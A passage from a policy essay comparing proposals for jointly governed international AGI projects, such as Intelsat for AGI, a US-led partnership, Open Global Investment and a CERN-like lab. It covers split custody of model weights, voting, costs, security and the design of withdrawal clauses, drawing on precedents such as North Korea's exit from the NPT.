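The founders would also share custody of the model's weights. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, and nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. The original Intelsat gave members broad access to its technical data, but Forethought suggests, in a discussion of its earlier report, that an AI version could share less and give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights.

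One suitable method is Shamir's secret sharing, which would be simplest to apply to the short key that unlocks the weights, since the weights take up terabytes. The project picks a fifth-degree polynomial curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each founder gets one other point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is such a curve through their five points.

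If the project broke up, the result would depend on who sided with whom. In a dispute between the United States and all the others, the eight partners could unlock the weights and run them on their half of the computers, while the United States could not. If the five English-speaking founders fell out with the four chip-supply countries, neither side would have the six shares needed to unlock a stored copy. Any country that fell out with all the others could not unlock the weights with its one share, and the others could continue without it.

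In theory, the eight partners could do better than the United States in a complete split, but they might not in practice because the encryption protects only stored copies of the weights. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. By the time of any dispute, six founders would already have agreed to deploy the model, and thousands of chips on both sides would be running it. The United States could keep its half running and try to copy the decrypted weights from the machines' memory.

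Secure hardware could make copying harder by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip. The project could also require new permission each time a machine restarted. If four founders withheld permission, the service would gradually lose capacity as machines failed or were restarted for maintenance. But large data centres restart machines constantly, so the founders would have to automate approvals, and the system would be no safer than the software that issued them.

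Split weights protect new models better than older ones. If the United States took over the project the day after a training run ended, the newest model might still be locked. But the contractor's staff would know how they had made it and could train another with the computers on American soil, so the encryption might delay the United States by only a few months. The weights are also easiest to steal during training, when they have to be in use.

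The proposal is therefore better at discouraging an American takeover than at keeping one partner supplied. A ministry would benefit more from a working copy in its own country than from one-ninth of a key, provided it could restart that copy without asking the other founders.

### Three other ways to share a project

Other proposals divide votes, money and custody differently.

| Design | Votes | Ownership | Access | Custody of weights |
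|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | By equity; six of nine founders must also approve major decisions in the main version | 52% American; the rest spread among other countries and private buyers | API access to models the project chooses to offer | Encrypted and split among the founders |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States decides; allies are consulted | Governments and companies share the investment | API, or a copy held by a licensed body in each country | American site, perhaps with licensed copies abroad |
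| Open Global Investment | By shareholding, perhaps with several classes of share | Private and public investors worldwide | Whatever the company sells and its home government permits | The company, perhaps with some copies abroad |
| CERN-like laboratory | Probably one vote per country | Member governments | Depends on the founding treaty | The laboratory, in its host country |

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which the United States worked with its allies and a main contractor. The allies were placed in three tiers based on how much they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how early they got access.

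Belfield thinks the United States would probably reject any voting system that could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote it. Allies could still object or leave, which Hirschman called voice and exit. Belfield argues that this would force the United States to keep most of them reasonably content. But he would put the data centres in the United States, so allies that left after helping to pay for them would leave without the computers.

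Belfield also describes two ways to supply the finished model. Users in allied countries could reach it through a central API, which the United States could switch off. Alternatively, the project could securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous uses.

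The second version could protect a partner from a sudden cut-off better than Intelsat for AGI would, even though the partner would have no vote. Its licensed body could keep running the model after a cut-off. It would lose updates, and a licence might include a remote lock, but the United States would have to do more than send a letter to an American company to stop it. In a short dispute, a country would be safer with a working copy than with a vote, though the vote would matter more for decisions about how powerful the next model should be.

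Under Open Global Investment, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom, a philosopher, calls this basically the status quo. That is one of its main advantages, because the model relies on company law that investors already understand, and countries wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty first.

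Broad ownership need not mean broad control, however. Bostrom suggests three classes of share as an illustration, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one vote each, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Foreign investors could own nearly the whole company and still be outvoted every time. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but he suggests reserving the shares with more votes for founders and for countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

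Bostrom wants the American government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The American government could still stop the company from selling a product, and Bostrom accepts that it might restrict exports for military reasons. A foreign government could therefore keep receiving dividends after its ministries had lost access. The foreign government might have a stronger position if the company kept data centres on its territory, since Bostrom notes that it could seize them as a last resort.

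A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that governments own and run together. CERN, the European particle physics centre, gives each member state one vote. If the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI used that rule, five of them could outvote the United States. A CERN for AI is the most equal of the designs, which probably makes it the least attractive to the United States.

Belfield understands why people compare a joint AI project to CERN, since particle physics and AI training both need expensive shared machines. But CERN's work has little military value, while a frontier model could be an important strategic asset. Bostrom adds that it would be difficult to keep secrets in a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. A CERN-like project could admit only close allies, but the location of its computers would still matter a great deal. The United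 States could seize any computers on its territory. If they were in Switzerland, the laboratory would still need chips that the United States could refuse to export.

### Why would the United States join?

The United States could build AGI without partners, so any joint project has to offer it something. Forethought lists several benefits:

- Other countries would share the cost.
- Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if their own countries had a say.
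- The United States would be first in line for chips, and other members could agree not to supply its rivals.
- Formal checks would make it harder for one person or agency to seize control of the technology.

Sharing the cost is a weaker reason for the United States to join than it first appears. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, but countries in good standing would get their combined 10% stake free, so the other shareholders would have to cover it. The United States would then pay $578 billion of each trillion, the other eight founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion. Private investors now pay for most American AI development, so if the government funded the American share, joining would cost taxpayers far more than leaving the work to companies.

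Belfield thinks that some future AI projects might be too expensive for companies alone and need public money. Several governments could then share the debt, and companies could still invest and make a profit. He also thinks a joint project would look less threatening to China, because the United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing.

Secure supplies of chips are a better reason to join, but Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, isn't among the founders. Forethought leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join later. Taiwan could buy equity under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for its chip factories. But it wouldn't count towards the six founders, so it would have less say than New Zealand despite being the most important chip manufacturer. If Taiwan would cooperate only in return for a vote on major decisions,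 the United States and the other founders would have to choose between Taiwan's help and a better chance of China joining.

The partners could also apply pressure through the supplies and markets they control, or by starting their own developer. Forethought's more extreme examples include cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. It suggests that a group of democracies agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington. It also argues that these threats need not be very believable, because the project would require so little of the United States. That is probably right, but the partners would also get little in return for the alternatives they gave up.

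Whether the United States would join an international project depends largely on what its leaders expect from AI. If they see it as another important technology, like electricity, they will mostly focus on the drawbacks of joining. If they think AI could soon improve itself so quickly that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, they will expect other governments to take desperate measures, and joining becomes more attractive. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

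The original Intelsat is some evidence that a leading country might want partners. The United States committed to an international system without much pressure from its allies, because it wanted to win support in poorer countries during the Cold War. But communications satellites had less military value than AGI would. The June order also suggests that today's officials would find it hard to accept needing five other countries' votes to deploy a model.

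Companies might resist too. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms*, a LessWrong post, rates existing AI developers' likely openness as low for an Intelsat-style or CERN-style project, but medium or better for Bostrom's model, because they would keep their businesses and could sell more shares. Belfield expects companies to oppose nationalisation in court, which is one reason he wants a partnership in which they can profit.

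### Speed, security and a single supplier

Six governments might take weeks to approve a new model, and a rival developer could release one in the meantime. Intelsat for AGI limits this problem by leaving most decisions to the United States, but deployment is one of the exceptions. If installing a safety fix counted as deployment, the project could be dangerously slow to respond to something like the June jailbreak. If it didn't, the United States could make substantial changes to a model in the name of safety without asking anyone. The treaty could let engineers install a fix immediately and have the founders review it afterwards.

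Under the plan, the project would deal with competition by getting far ahead of everyone else. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out, and its members would stop competing with it. This might give it time to slow down when a model seemed dangerous. The plan would also make AI advance sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over the later stages.

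Sharing the project also creates more targets for spies, because every data centre running the model would have a working copy and half of the computing power would be abroad. Splitting the key protects only stored copies, since a thief would need pieces from six countries. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. He adds that several of the spies were American, so keeping allies out wouldn't have been enough to prevent the leaks.

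In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level should stop criminal gangs, but resisting a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. At those levels, staff might have to accept intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and windowless offices. Researchers who dislike these conditions could leave, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a bad decision.

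A single project would also concentrate power. Belfield estimates that his partnership could eventually reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Forethought hopes that several democracies would watch one another and keep any one leader from using AGI to become a dictator. This is a good argument for preferring a joint project to an American government monopoly, but a less convincing one for preferring it to several competing companies. Forethought counts the risk of abuse of power as a disadvantage of its plan compared with regulated private development.

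A monopoly would also prevent partner countries from switching to a second American supplier, and the founders would decide whether to publish any weights. Members would have a say in their supplier but would depend on it more. To reduce the risk from this dependence, they could ask for a standing exception that let each country keep and run the previous model, even during a dispute.

MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is a good idea. In Forethought's annotated version, he writes that he now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will be fairly limited and that commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for replacing competing companies with one project. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further.

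Most of the world would remain outside the group that makes the major decisions. The nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's population, and none of them is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. MacAskill admits that this is unjust but thinks it may be the only arrangement the United States would accept. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted API access and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

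They would also get a share of the profits. If the project made $1 trillion in a year and paid it all out, each country would receive about $260 million, plus $6 for each of its inhabitants. Kenya would receive around $600 million in total, which is useful but doesn't make up for having no say in the rules. If the founders decided that Kenya was no longer in good standing, it would lose the payment, the API access and its trade in AI products all at once, with no vote on the decision.

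## How easy should it be to leave?

A country that keeps losing votes in a joint AI project may want to leave. Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear whether a member could leave and what it could take with it. The Pax Silica declaration has no such clause either.

### What a withdrawal clause has to settle

A departing partner and the members it leaves behind would disagree about almost every part of the clause.

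| Question | What the departing partner would want | What the others would want |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A quick exit for itself | Time to negotiate or prepare |
| Grounds | Any reason | A stated reason that they can examine |
| Service during notice | Full service, with updates | The right to hold back sensitive new models |
| Money | A refund, or payment for its share | No duty to buy it out during an expensive training run |
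| Chips | Those it paid for or hosts | Limits on how it uses them |
| Weights | A working copy | Deletion, or a ban on copying and retraining |
| Data | Its records back, and no copies left behind | To keep models already trained on those records |
| Staff | Freedom to work on a national project | Protection for the project's secrets |
| Duties after leaving | As few as possible | Security and safety rules that continue |

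Some of these terms are hard to enforce. Nobody can be sure that a government has deleted every copy of a model's weights. The project could delete a ministry's records, but it couldn't easily remove what a model had already learned from them. Staff would remember how the project trained its models, much as British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a good deal about building a bomb.

Money is easier to divide, but a member that leaves without agreed terms may get little back for what it paid, as happened to Britain with Galileo.

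### Leaving with nothing, one model or everything

A country that leaves with nothing loses its service when the notice period ends, so its right to leave gives it little bargaining power. In the invented bargaining example, a partner got 45 a year by staying. If it would get only 10 outside the arrangement, the provider state knows it is unlikely to leave.

A country that keeps the current model without updates would notice little difference on the first day, provided it already had the chips and staff to run it. But the model would become outdated, and if open-weight models stayed as close to the frontier as they are now, anyone could download an equally good one within a few months. The right to keep a copy therefore gives the country only those few months, perhaps more in cyber defence, where open-weight models are further behind the frontier, but that may be enough time to switch suppliers.

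When the country receives its copy also matters. If it gets the weights only after leaving, it can't use them during a dispute it hopes to settle without leaving. A copy that already runs in its own data centre helps both during such a dispute and after leaving.

Letting a departing country keep everything, including the training code, the data and its share of the chips, would make the project hard to finance. On Forethought's figures, the eight smaller founders would pay an average of roughly $20 billion each towards a $1 trillion training run. A founder that could leave with the finished model and the means to build on it would have little reason to pay for the next run. The other founders would expect this and might refuse to pay for the first. The project could therefore probably offer a departing country no more than one ageing model.

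### The case for easy exit

When governments designed the International Monetary Fund in 1944, the Western powers wanted votes weighted in their favour. Weaker countries, which feared that later decisions would go against them, got an exit clause. An adviser to the US State Department observed that these countries' freedom to leave "acts as a brake" on the large voters, according to *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans.

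*Insuring the Weak* (2024) found a similar pattern in the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005. Exit clauses appear in 41% of organisations that decide unanimously, 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per country, and 77% of those with weighted votes. Members that can veto a decision have less need to leave. Intelsat for AGI would have weighted votes but no exit clause, which would put it in the minority of such organisations. These figures fit the explanation that weaker countries would have stayed out without exit clauses, but they don't prove it.

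An earlier working paper by the same researchers models how the brake works. A weak member gains θ from joining. The powerful members can later pass a change that benefits them by x and reduces the weak member's gain by the same amount, to θ − x. If the weak member can leave freely, it will do so once x exceeds θ. The powerful members anticipate this and ask for less, so an exit clause can have an effect even if no member ever uses it or threatens to.

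A withdrawal clause protects a partner less as the partner becomes more dependent, even if the clause itself doesn't change. Suppose membership is worth 20 a year more to a partner than being outside. The provider state can make membership worse by up to 20 a year before the partner leaves. If the partner then lets its old systems decay, and its position outside worsens by 30 a year, the provider state can make membership worse by up to 50.

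Easy exit is most useful to countries that have kept an alternative. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a country that aligns with a superpower monitors the risks and keeps enough technical staff to preserve its options. For countries that spread their reliance more widely, it suggests setting aside money and agreeing terms with other suppliers in advance.

### The case against

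If a country left the project with a working model, inspectors might no longer be able to check whether its copy was secure or still had its safeguards.

Easy exit could weaken safety rules even if no government left. Suppose the project delays a model for more testing, but one government's companies want it immediately. Their government could threaten to leave, and the others might shorten the tests to keep that government in the project. Governments can use this threat just as effectively against sensible rules as against unfair ones.

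Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice. In one of his examples, the parents who care most about quality tend to be the first to move their children from public to private schools, so the public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. In an AI project, the countries with the best alternatives would probably leave first. If the Netherlands and Japan left the Intelsat for AGI project, the remaining partners would have much less leverage over Washington.

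When switching is hard, customers can be more inclined to use voice, meaning to complain rather than leave. Hirschman (1980) describes a firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs. The firm would rather complain than start again with another supplier, and the supplier has its own investment to protect. He also thought complaints were especially useful when producers were still learning how to meet a demand, because a customer who leaves silently tells them very little.

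A ministry that has spent two years adapting its work to one model is in a similar position to that firm, and the developer could learn a lot about public services from its complaints. But the developer has usually invested far less in the ministry, so it has less reason to listen. It would take the complaints more seriously if the ministry could credibly leave. The option to exit can therefore strengthen members' voice as well as weaken it, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether the members that could leave stay to argue first.

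### How withdrawal threats have fared

Governments often threaten to leave international organisations but seldom do. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and reports that governments don't carry out about 90% of their threats. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats and over 50 exits in regional organisations since 1945. This suggests either that governments follow through more often in regional organisations or that the two teams count threats differently.

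Some threats to leave succeed. In October 2018 the United States sent the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, a letter giving a year's notice of withdrawal. Clivaz (2018) read parts of it to the members the next day, in *Statement of UPU Deputy Director General Pascal Clivaz*. The United States then used the notice period as a deadline for bargaining. It negotiated lower costs, particularly compared with China, and took back its notice before the year was up.

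President Trump's threat that same year to leave NATO also led allies to raise their defence spending faster. But both threats came from the United States, the member the others most needed. A small country that threatened to leave an American AI arrangement would have much less effect, unless several others were ready to leave with it.

Leaving an international organisation damages a country's reputation. In their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas associate it with lower investor confidence and a smaller chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Other states also become less willing to sign treaties with the country. The book finds that the material costs of leaving economic organisations are limited on average. But governments tend to leave when they can bear the losses, so this average may understate the costs for a country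 that depends on imported AI.

About half of the countries that withdraw later return. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left in 2018, came back in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. A withdrawal clause should therefore specify how a former member can rejoin and whether it would regain the votes it had before.

In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one departure rarely destroys an organisation, though the risk rises when a founder leaves. An American-led AI project could survive New Zealand's departure but probably not that of the United States, so easy exit for the provider state is the greater danger to partners. Daßler and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could include special penalties for powerful members.

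### Leaving a supplier and leaving a safety agreement

A country that stops buying AI models mostly harms itself, but one that leaves an agreement to limit dangerous AI development could put everyone at risk. Similarly, Daßler and colleagues say that exit clauses undermine cooperation when its benefits reach everyone, but not when only members enjoy them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, examines how an agreement of this kind should end. It assumes that NATO members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap could end because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or a member could want to leave before then. Finke wants the design to make success more likely and early departure less likely, and compares seven approaches:

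- having no conditions for relaxing the limits, so that ending them would normally need everyone's consent
- setting an end date, with a vote on whether to extend
- letting a member withdraw after extraordinary events
- waiting for enough progress in safety research and in society's preparedness
- imposing limits now and agreeing later on the conditions for lifting them
- waiting until AI systems already in use stop causing harmful incidents
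- waiting for governments to create a single, global AI project

Finke cares most about whether a condition tracks the danger, and then about whether it respects national sovereignty. Progress in preparedness tracks the danger best but is hard to define. Individual withdrawal respects sovereignty but is weak evidence that AI has become safe.

The paper recommends combining several of these options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

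Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a competitor could catch up. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before it had built a data centre. The fastest data centre so far took around four months to build. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty is an odd precedent because any member could end it with two years' notice and no explanation, and Japan did. The five-year limit also gives an easy way out to a government that wants to resume the race, since it could refuse to agree to any conditions. Finke suggests fixing this by letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions.

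A country bound by a cap may need to leave quickly if an outsider is catching up. Notice serves a different purpose in a supply arrangement, where a partner that relies on imported models needs the provider state to leave slowly.

Intelsat for AGI would combine access to AI and a cap on training in one treaty. A member unhappy with its service couldn't leave without also appearing to abandon the safety rules. Another member could threaten to break the cap unless it got cheaper access. If the project cut a member off, that member would have the most reason to train its own model just when the others most wanted to stop it.

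Separate withdrawal clauses would reduce this problem. A country could leave the supply arrangement but stay bound by the training cap. If the provider state ended the supply, though, holding the partner to the full cap would be unfair, because the partner accepted the cap partly in return for access. The treaty could then let the partner train a larger model for its own public services, under inspection.

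### North Korea's exit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also combines restraint with supply by promising cooperation on civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this clause to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters added that a departing member must also notify the UN Security Council and explain its reasons, though the member still judges for itself whether those reasons are good enough.

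North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but suspended it on the last day of the three-month notice period. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that the earlier notice still counted, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. North Korea had expelled UN monitors a few weeks earlier, but said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, PBS (2003) reported.

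The NPT's notice period exists to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* notes that North Korea left the Council only one day, and criticizes the Council for still ignoring the case more than two years later. More notice would have achieved little if the Council had no intention of acting.

In April 2003, after a new three-month notice period would have ended, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty because North Korea hadn't followed the proper withdrawal procedure (VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003)). The legal dispute didn't stop North Korea from testing nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the tests, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010).

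Tying inspections to treaty membership was a more avoidable weakness. North Korea's main inspection agreement lasted only while the country belonged to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal would also have ended its duty to admit inspectors, as the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains. An AI agreement could avoid this by attaching inspection duties to each chip and each copy of the weights, so that those duties continue after a country leaves.

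North Korea is an extreme case, and a stricter withdrawal clause probably wouldn't have stopped it from leaving. There is also little to compare it with, since SIPRI describes its departure as the first time a country invoked such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. North Korea took more than three years after leaving to test a bomb, but a country that left with a model's weights could use them the same day. Inspection rules for AI would therefore have to be in place before the project delivered the weights.

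### What Intelsat for AGI leaves open

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of a treaty with no withdrawal clause can leave if all the other members consent. Otherwise, it has to show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. To justify leaving, a partner could argue that Intelsat for AGI was partly a business venture and only an interim arrangement. The United States could reply that a treaty meant to stop countries racing each other would make no sense if they could leave. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

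The Convention also lets members respond to a serious breach by another party. This might not help a partner that had lost access, because the draft does not entitle members to the project's best model.

The draft gives the project ownership of its models and other intellectual property, so a departing founder would have no obvious claim to a copy. It doesn't say whether the founder could keep the chips on its territory, sell its equity or keep its piece of the encrypted weights.

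A country that left would lose its votes, and it might still have to follow the main restriction, the training cap, in practice, because breaking the cap would mean losing its good standing and its trade in AI products.

Members could add a withdrawal clause later, but amendments need two-thirds of the votes and the United States could block them. Partners would do better to insist on one before they sign, while they can still refuse to join.

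### Designs in between

The treaty could set different notice periods for different members, such as three months for a partner and a year for the provider state. The difference is partly justified because a partner can prepare before it announces its own departure but may have no warning of the provider's. Most international organisations have waiting periods of six months to a year, and a country that has to buy chips for its fallback could easily need the full year.

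Some duties could continue after the notice period. Huikuri and Shim (2025) point out in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* that treaties differ in how long a state stays bound after it decides to leave. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could similarly end deliveries of new models immediately but keep existing public services running for another two years.

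A country could also leave only part of an arrangement. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. A member of an AI project might stop paying for new training runs and give up its votes on them, but still buy API access and follow the safety rules. The price of that access would have to include a fair share of the training costs, or too many members would choose this option.

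Regular renegotiation might prevent some departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations review members' grievances together at set intervals instead of answering each demand separately. The effect of renegotiation would depend on what happened if the talks failed. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force for three years after the target date for replacing them, which suited the United States. If an AI supply agreement expired instead, the partner would be under more pressure than the supplier to reach a new deal.

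A better rule would keep the service running during the talks and, if they failed by a fixed date, let the partner leave with a working copy of the current model. This would give the provider state a reason to negotiate without requiring it to hand over its training code. But the provider would have to place the weights in the partner's country before any dispute began, which American officials have good security reasons to resist.
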